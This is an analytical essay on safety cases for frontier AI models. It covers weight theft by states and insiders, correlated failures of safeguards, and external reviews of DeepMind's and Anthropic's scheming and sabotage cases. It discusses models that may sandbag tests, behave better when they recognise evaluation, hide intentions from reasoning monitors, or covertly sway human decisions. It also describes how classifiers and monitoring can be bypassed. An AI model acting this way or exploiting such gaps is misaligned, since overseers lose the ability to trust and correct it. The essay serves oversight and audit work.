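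However, the sum gives uplift the same weight whoever has it. A spy agency that steals M may want it for code-breaking and have no interest in a mass-casualty attack. If the thief is only a tenth as likely as M's malicious users to turn the uplift into such an attack, the theft term shrinks to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the total to 5.5%. If there is also a 20% chance that the thief's copy leaks to those users, the average weight on the theft rises from 0.1 to 0.28 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), the theft term to 2.8%, and the total to 7.3%. The excluded attacker therefore adds between one and ten percentage points, depending on what happens after the theft.

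The sum also leaves out time. A theft in the eleventh month affects little of the year that M's case covers, but the thief still has the copy after the case expires. The thief can also make M more capable than the version the developer sells, so "all of the uplift" may not be the maximum. The sum also treats the 5% and the 10% as unrelated, although better safeguards give attackers more reason to steal the weights.

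### When adversaries work together

The adversaries discussed so far acted alone, but a state can also work through an insider. RAND's list of ways to obtain model weights includes bribery, extortion and candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own agent hired. In all three, the state provides money and patience, while the insider provides access. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND scored each type of attack separately and acknowledges that this doesn't capture attackers' ability to combine several.

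That matters because developers often justify a safety claim by pointing to several barriers. Two of M's barriers are the rule that two employees must approve any copy of the weights and the monitoring that should detect a theft. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that 5% of the time, a single recruited employee defeats both. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, so some of its failures now have this shared cause and the rest happen separately. Let q be the chance that a barrier fails when there is no recruited employee, which is the situation the other 95% of the time:

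0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

Both barriers fail either because of the employee or because both happen to fail separately:

0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 0.05 + 0.0026 = 5.3%

The attacker now gets past both barriers about five times as often, although each barrier is as reliable as before. If the developer tested the barriers one at a time, it would measure a 10% failure rate for each in both situations, so it couldn't tell which situation it was in.

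A third barrier of the same quality helps very little if the same employee can defeat it too. All three would fail together 5.01% of the time, only slightly less often than two barriers would, whereas three independent barriers would do so 0.1% of the time. If the employee can't defeat the third barrier and it fails independently 10% of the time, the figure drops to about 0.5%. Such a barrier might be a limit on outgoing data that only the cloud company can change.

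Barrett and colleagues caution that their confidence calculation assumes the claims are independent, and suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give better results. Against an adversary, the arguments have to differ in who could defeat them as well as in content. Two test reports that use different methods still lack this diversity if one manager can edit both.

An insider can also help malicious users. A member of M's account team could clear the warnings on a friend's account and explain which requests the classifier tends to miss. B1 and B2 would fail together for that friend, even if neither had a technical fault.

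Several attackers can also together defeat a branch that would survive any one of them. An untrained user can't retrain M, and an engineer who leaks the weights may have no interest in weapons. But if a skilled stranger retrains the leaked copy and publishes it, the untrained user gets a model that the trial never tested. M's top claim then also fails in the first row of the table, the only row where it had held firmly.

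### The dispute over excluding states

Anthropic does not intend its security to withstand the most capable states, arguing that no frontier developer can yet stop them. Its February report recommends an industry-wide standard with a similar limit. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also take precautions against "opportunistic theft", a term that poorly describes a state operation lasting years.

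There is a good case for this exclusion. If a regulator required protection that nobody can provide, developers would have to withhold their models or claim security they don't have. When the exclusion is stated openly, readers at least know where the protection ends.

RAND says discussions of commercial companies often leave out high-priority state operations, but it considers them necessary to include because frontier models may matter for national security. The former White House officials Brianna Rosen and Anne Neuberger also want stronger protection.

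Both positions can be right. A developer that can't stop theft by a state is right not to promise that it can, but this gives it no reason to leave such theft out of its risk estimate.

To leave theft by a state out of its safety case, a developer must also argue that the theft would add little harm. It could argue that a state already has its own experts and would gain little from the model. In February, Anthropic made a version of this argument about new kinds of biological weapons, judging that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help groups that were already well resourced.

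The main objection is that a stolen model can spread to people without such experts. Anthropic lists this possibility but considers it unlikely. A state has good reason to keep a stolen model secret, since a leak would also help its rivals, but it may not succeed. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

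Another objection is that a headline can easily omit the exclusion, as Anthropic's did in February. The developer can fix this by rewording the headline, so the objection applies only to careless exclusions. The arguments about experts and spread are harder to settle, and the answers depend on the kind of harm.

#### Biological weapons

States with weapons programmes already employ biologists, so the argument from expertise should work well here. In February, some evidence supported it. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to use Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would rule out the level of danger it was testing for. Experts who questioned the model for two days generally found that it made research faster and broader but was poor at judging which ideas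 were plausible.

The argument was much weaker by June. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for new kinds of weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A state that stole the weights would have Mythos 5 without safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in the same card that this version "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

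MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the same finding for the later Mythos 5.1, notes that the assessment depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. It encourages Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. A developer can't assume that experts would gain little from its newest model until such work shows this.

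A state might still hesitate to release a disease that could infect its own population, but not everyone who might obtain a leaked copy of the model would share that restraint. For known weapons, the safeguards exist mainly to keep novices from getting help, and a leak would give those novices the model without them. For the strongest models, the danger of a leak is therefore reason enough to include states in the biological risk estimate, even if the state itself never uses the weapon.

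#### Cyberattacks

States already have many hackers. RAND cites an FBI director's remark implying that China had more than 175,000. For a state with that many, a stolen model might add little to what its best hackers can do, but it could let the state attack many more targets. Anthropic's September threat report describes attackers working faster and more broadly, with fewer resources, while using the company's weaker models.

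Some researchers think theft would add little for a different reason, which is that smaller, cheaper and openly available models may already do much of what Mythos can (Fortune, 2026). Fortune cites research by the security firm AISLE on several of the software flaws that Anthropic had publicised. If the researchers are right, the argument applies to leaks as well as to theft by states, because anyone could get similar help without a stolen copy. But spotting a flaw that someone else has already announced is easier than finding it in a large program, so the comparison would have to test whether the smaller models can find the flaws themselves.

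Encryption is a clearer exception to the argument from expertise. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, and the National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material, hoping to read it later. A state with years of stored messages could benefit from such a tool, since its experts evidently can't yet read them. However, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that officials don't consider the risk immediate.

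The argument from expertise thus works for attacks that states can already carry out at the scale they want, but not for new abilities or a large increase in scale. Anthropic's August report has no cyber chapter and no rating for cyber risk, as ai.rud.is points out, so readers can't tell how much difference, if any, the exclusion of states makes. thezvi understands the reasoning that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a risk report needs to deal with them anyway.

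#### General capability

A stolen frontier model is valuable partly for work unrelated to any particular weapon. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has found that models are consistently improving at simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, which have typically required experienced analysts or highly trained engineers. A state with such people could use a stolen model to multiply their work, and the more experts it has, the more it may be able to do with the model. Having experts may therefore make theft matter more, contrary to the argument that it makes theft unimportant.

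A stolen model could also help with AI research. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of problems that the company's researchers had previously solved, chosen to exclude those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Model 2 is well short of that, but a thief would still gain a capable research assistant without paying to train it. Using it on a large scale would take a lot of computing power, so a state with big data centres would gain more than one without them.

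Anthropic's account of the danger centres on a state. It warns in the August report that an authoritarian regime with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could gain a major advantage in war and surveillance. The regime could do this without leaking the model to anyone. A risk estimate that left out states would omit the adversary Anthropic is warning about.

Anthropic implicitly accepts this in its plans. It intends to complete ambitious security projects aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers" by the time its models reach its threshold for automated research. The exclusion should therefore be temporary, and a safety case that relies on it should specify the capability level at which it ends.

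## Independent review and rechecking of assumptions

If nobody outside the company checks a safety case, the developer alone judges whether it was reasonable to leave some possible situations out. Outside reviewers can find assumptions the writers missed, but they examine the case as it stood on one date. Attackers, staff and the model all change afterwards, so the developer has to recheck even the assumptions a reviewer has accepted.

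### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives an idea of what outsiders can learn with little help. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, the method behind much of M's audit, and one of the method's inventors, Robin Bloomfield, was on the team. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

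DeepMind argues that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals): stealth as good as that of the best humans, and situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

The reviewers found that the top claim went further than this argument. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but DeepMind argues only about harm through scheming, and elsewhere uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covers a person who misuses a scheming model. DeepMind's safety policy assesses misuse and misalignment separately, so both assessments may miss a combination of the two, such as an engineer secretly training a model to misbehave.

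DeepMind also provided no system model, a description of the system's parts and how they interact. The reviewers drew their own, with 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. The others can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that couldn't work out where it was running might find the answer in its instructions.

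The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. Publishing those ten was candid and saved the reviewers work. DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0's rules, the top claim stays unsupported until someone answers each defeater or justifies accepting it.

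#### How strong the evidence was

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini performed on them, but only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided useful evidence for DeepMind's claim and two provided weak evidence against it.

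Two of the reviewers also tried weighing the evidence with probabilities, as the auditor did for M's monitoring. They found that the exercise made them think harder, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much for their results to be combined. A reviewer with little time could reasonably skip this exercise.

#### The three counter-cases

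The reviewers developed three counter-cases, each against something the argument depends on. The reviewers claim only that DeepMind hasn't shown that Gemini can't cause severe harm, not that it will.

The reviewers note that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests, and that DeepMind gave no reason to rule this out. They also note that safety engineers typically want the chance of severe failure to be around one in a billion, which nobody can establish just by testing a system from the outside. To be 95% confident of such a rate, a developer would need about three billion random tests without a failure. Even then, the result wouldn't cover an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.

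Another counter-case concerns human oversight, including the premise that ordinary supervision stops people from causing severe harm. In one DeepMind test, models swayed human decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time.

The last counter-case is that DeepMind assessed the product but not the organisation behind it. Its tests of one version are weak evidence about the next unless somebody controls the changes between them. The results also hold only if nobody has tampered with the testing software and managers don't weaken safeguards under commercial pressure. A dishonest insider could exploit any of these gaps, so this counter-case matters most for the assumptions about people.

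#### Whether the standard was fair

The reviewers held the argument to the standards for deploying a system that could cause severe harm, though they acknowledge that it may have been a research exercise. The document that lists Gemini's test results cites the argument, but DeepMind's safety policy describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If DeepMind never relied on the argument to release the model, the missing engineering documents and approval rules matter much less. The complaints about repetitive tests and an overbroad claim would still apply, because the evidence in a research paper should also support its conclusions.

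Some findings also reflect the reviewers' choice of method. They faulted DeepMind for arguing that the lack of either of two abilities is enough to show a model is safe, partly because their guidance discourages that structure. But they also made the substantive point that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm.

The time a review takes is a bigger problem than its cost. DeepMind limited its case to models that followed within four months, and the review took three months. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, they would have finished with only a month left. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, since many of the problems were visible on first reading. A developer in a hurry could therefore ask for a short first review to check whether the case is complete enough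 to examine.

### What METR's access to Anthropic changed

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage by Anthropic's models, it had much more contact with the developer than the DeepMind reviewers did. This meant METR could ask for missing information instead of guessing at it, as the DeepMind reviewers had to.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for writing down bad intentions while it reasoned. Such penalties might teach the model to hide those intentions. Anthropic first answered that such pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

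METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading. It interviewed one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence about a whole company, but the method is a good way to check assumptions about insiders. For example, if a manager writes that two people approve every copy of the weights, an engineer who makes the copies can say whether that happens.

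METR's ten assumptions were about the model and the information METR had received. A checklist covering human adversaries could include whether any request can reach the model with its classifier off, who holds copies of the weights, and which staff can edit the logs. An honest developer may answer wrongly, as Anthropic did about training, but being asked for details gives it a reason to check again.

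#### What METR disputed

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Claude Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It disputed much of Anthropic's reasoning, particularly the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

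METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. At first, three called this likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one who believed it. They may have had good reasons, but METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on them.

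METR also objected that Anthropic's 2026 report left out an assumption. In 2025, Anthropic had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. METR maintained this objection after Anthropic revised the report. Reviewers should therefore compare each safety case with the previous one, since a new version can omit an assumption that the argument still depends on.

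Anthropic showed METR the five passages it had redacted, but these had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions mattered more. They resolved some objections and made others less serious, though they didn't always make Anthropic look better. Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

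#### What the reviews left out

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for expected corrections, and METR (2026) recommends reading the first. That version lets readers see what the developer got wrong before anyone challenged it.

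METR's review covered one section of Anthropic's February report. The contractors' unfiltered access to Claude affected a different section, on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who saw only that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed it had checked both sections. The review also didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review appeared. A developer that advertises an outside review should name the claims and models the reviewer examined.

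### Safety engineers' criticism of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the idea of a safety case from other industries but little of the practice. Researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to their use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. But if AI developers leave out the techniques those fields rely on, the fields' record is no reason to expect good results in AI.

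The main omission is work done before the system is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are one part of the argument for its safety. Many AI safety cases start with a completed model and argue that it is safe because testers failed to find problems with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision without making the system safer.

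They also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for placing evidence directly under a claim, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's case. This makes an unstated assumption easy to miss, because nobody has had to write out the step that depends on it.

Buhl and colleagues' work partly answers the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, who acknowledge that it discusses safety across a system's whole life, though only briefly. A developer could also reply that many of a model's abilities emerge in training rather than being designed, so a safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model than it would for an engineered part such as a turbine blade.

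This reply doesn't cover the decisions people do make, such as what biology data to train on or who can switch off a classifier. If Anthropic had kept a safety case up to date from May 2025, an engineer might have had to record which traffic would carry the flag that disabled its classifiers, and somebody could then have asked who was sending that traffic.

The criticism is less persuasive on security. Feakins and colleagues object to a "national security safety case" because engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate, despite some efforts to combine them. That separation works badly when a thief can make a safety claim false. Engineers developed security-informed safety in response to this problem.

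### Defeaters written by language models

Outside reviewers are scarce, so researchers have tried using language models to suggest defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 machine-written doubts about two industrial safety cases. One covered adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance from the car ahead. The other covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from damage by its own beam.

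In an earlier study, Viger and colleagues had asked two safety experts to score every defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured how far the experts agreed with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

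| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

For cruise control, the experts gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. One expert gave the top score to 55 of the 75 explanations and the other to 50, so both thought most were specific and reasonable, but they didn't agree on which ones were weak.

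Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the experts' scores, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no errors. They trained it on defeaters that both experts had scored the same way, so it learned from the clearer examples. Such software could help a reviewer sort hundreds of suggestions, but it only imitates judgements about how well a doubt is written. It doesn't determine whether the doubt is correct or whether the list omits a more serious one.

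M's auditor could use a language model to produce a long list of doubts and leave people to decide which ones matter. It would make sense to give the same list to experts with different backgrounds and look first at the doubts they disagree about. If a security engineer dismisses a doubt that a contractor manager considers serious, the manager may know about a route that the engineer has never used.

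### Keeping an approved assumption true

Once a reviewer accepts an assumption, the developer needs someone responsible for it, a way to notice if it fails, an expiry date for the approval, and a rule for what happens then. The DeepMind reviewers recommend several of these. They want developers to reassess a safety case when the model changes, its abilities jump, its use expands or new information about threats appears. They also want measurable limits beyond which the case no longer holds.

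M's developer could add this information to its register:

| Assumption | Owner | Sign of failure | Approval expires | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the classifier | Head of the serving platform | A harmless test phrase gets through on any route | After 26 days, or when anyone adds a route | Close the route until a check succeeds |
| The account team can link one person's accounts | Head of the account team | The team misses planted test accounts | After three months | Restrict new accounts to a weaker model |
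| Every copy of the weights is under the two-person rule | Head of security | A count finds an unlisted or missing copy | After three months, or when a new partner gets a copy | Stop all copying; treat branch C as false until someone accounts for every copy |
| Monitoring would detect a skilled thief | Head of security | None is likely | After each change to the monitoring, and at least every three months | Treat C2 as unsupported until a staged theft raises an alarm |

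The owner needs the authority to fix the problem. If the head of the serving platform has to ask an executive before closing a route, the developer should count the time that takes. The owner shouldn't run the only check, because a failed check may reflect badly on them. Someone from another team can plant the test accounts and report the result directly to whoever approved the safety case.

An expiry date is most useful when failure is hard to notice. A test phrase can reveal a broken classifier within a day, but a skilled thief may leave no sign, so the developer has to retest its monitoring without waiting for an alarm.

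The developer can work out how often to check from how long an attack takes. Suppose that a gap opens at a random moment, the developer checks every T days, and each check finds an existing gap with probability p. The gap will last on average half an interval until the next check, plus a full interval for each check that misses it:

average time to discovery = T × (1/2 + (1 − p)/p)

If each check has an 80% chance of catching a gap, checking every 90 days would find it after about 68 days on average. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 20 days with an unguarded M. To keep the average below 20 days, the developer would have to check about every 26 days, the limit in the first row of the table. Some gaps would still last longer, and an insider may open one just after a check, so daily test phrases and occasional unannounced checks would be safer.

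A developer may also undermine an assumption by improving its model. The DeepMind reviewers point out that planning and awareness of its surroundings make a model more useful, but DeepMind's safety argument depended on Gemini being weak in such areas. M's developer faces the same conflict if it claims that M gives little help with biology while training M to be a better assistant for biologists. The developer should repeat the uplift trial after M improves by a set amount, even if the approval hasn't expired.

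When an approval expires, the claim should count as unsupported until someone renews the approval. Otherwise, a busy team can postpone the check without consequence. Automatic expiry might force the developer to restrict a safe model because of a missed review, so a short extension is reasonable if someone outside the responsible team approves it and records why.

The person who approves the whole case also has to understand it. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down what they don't understand and whether it matters, and show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict the effects of a change. They designed tests of this understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone. M's chief executive could take a simple version, such as naming the claims that would fail if a contractor's key leaked. If the executive can't do this, their approval is a weak safeguard.

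### How much of the argument to publish

A public register of assumptions would show attackers which ones to try to break. For example, someone who learned that M's account team can't follow users across business accounts would know to open business accounts. But if the developer publishes only the safety case's conclusion, outsiders can't test the assumptions and may not believe them.

Secrecy does most to stop malicious users who have only a customer's account, and it would also keep them from learning that a contractor's job offers better access. It does less against contractors on an unguarded platform, who may discover that nothing blocks their requests, whatever the developer publishes. It also does less against a state, which may have recruited someone who can read the whole register.

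The DeepMind reviewers recommend controlled disclosure, in which the developer publishes the structure of the argument, its assumptions and limits, and at least some of the evidence. The developer may withhold details such as network layouts and the design of monitoring tools, but it should state that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

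For M, the public version could state that the top claim requires every request to pass through the classifier, that an outside team checked 14 routes in March, and that it found two gaps. The private version would identify the gaps. Once the developer had closed them, it could publish what went wrong, as software companies often do after releasing a fix. This delay works for a classifier, which the developer can fix, but not for stolen weights.

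METR judged Anthropic's redactions by how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether secrecy was worth the loss of openness, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report reasonable, but thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. It would also have changed one label from "public safety reasons" to "public safety and operational security reasons".

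A judgement of this kind gives the public some reason to trust hidden evidence, but only if a reviewer has seen that evidence. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but hadn't, and thezvi recommends that it request one next time. The report includes redacted caveats about protecting the weights, which outsiders have no good way to assess without such a review.

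Companies that build on a model also need more than its developer's conclusion. Barrett and colleagues considered a hypothetical robot manufacturer that uses an AI coding agent and must show that its robots are safe. They found that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. The manufacturer could learn from a confidential version which safeguards it has to add, and which of the developer's assumptions would fail if the manufacturer's own staff shared a key.

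### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. A visiting reviewer mostly learns what the company volunteers or reveals when asked. An embedded evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages may hear about a contractor platform without having known to ask about it.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. In METR's Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could remove sensitive information and veto publication. It used these powers only to have METR rephrase one minor issue. But if Anthropic had blocked a review, the public would probably never have learned the details, so the published reviews can't show how a company would treat a damaging one. METR said it wanted future reviews to have no such vetoes.

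Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than it had in its earlier work. METR tested internal models and studied the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside a company. According to METR (2026), the companies decided which private evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

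A company that controls which evidence is disclosed can still weaken a report, because METR may have to state a conclusion without giving the strongest reason for it. One remedy is fixed wording that lets the evaluator say whether the withheld evidence would make readers more worried, less worried or neither. The company would agree to this wording before the evaluator starts work and couldn't change it afterwards.

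Other conflicts of interest would remain even if the company edited nothing the evaluator wrote. An evaluator who hopes to return next year or to work for the company has a reason to avoid offending it. After months in the same office, the evaluator may also come to see weak controls as normal. A fixed term, funding from a source the company doesn't control, and a waiting period before the company can hire the evaluator would help. But a new evaluator needs time to learn how the company works, so very short terms would lose much of the benefit of working inside it.

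The evaluator also becomes an insider. If M's evaluator can run the model without its classifier, the auditor has to add them to the drawing of everyone with access. The evaluator usually doesn't need to copy the weights and shouldn't be able to edit the logs. Someone outside the developer should also check how the evaluator uses this access, because employees may be reluctant to challenge someone judging their work.

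### What the law requires

Anthropic commissioned the pilot review voluntarily. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own policy. A developer can cancel a voluntary review or narrow its question, and is most tempted to do so when it expects unfavorable findings.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can catch a long failure but will usually miss a short one. An audit on a random day each year would have about a 92% chance of falling within an eleven-month gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but only about an 8% chance of falling within a four-week gap. The auditor would also have to examine the right system. An insider who knows the date can restore a safeguard before the auditor arrives, so the auditor needs records from the rest of the year as well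 as a demonstration on the day.

The value of such an audit depends heavily on what the auditor has to check. If M's developer has a written policy of running the classifier on customer traffic, an auditor who checks only compliance with that policy could approve the developer while contractors use M unfiltered. An auditor who checks the safety claim would have to find out whether anyone can reach M without the classifier. That takes more time and access, but it would show whether branch B covers the contractors.

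New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses another gap, the lack of an agreed threshold for harm. The DeepMind reviewers consulted the Act when they had to choose their own definition of "severe harm". By their account, it describes a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or severely injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. M's developer counts only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. An attack that killed 200 would fall outside M's safety case but well above New York's threshold. An auditor should ask the developer to justify the difference.
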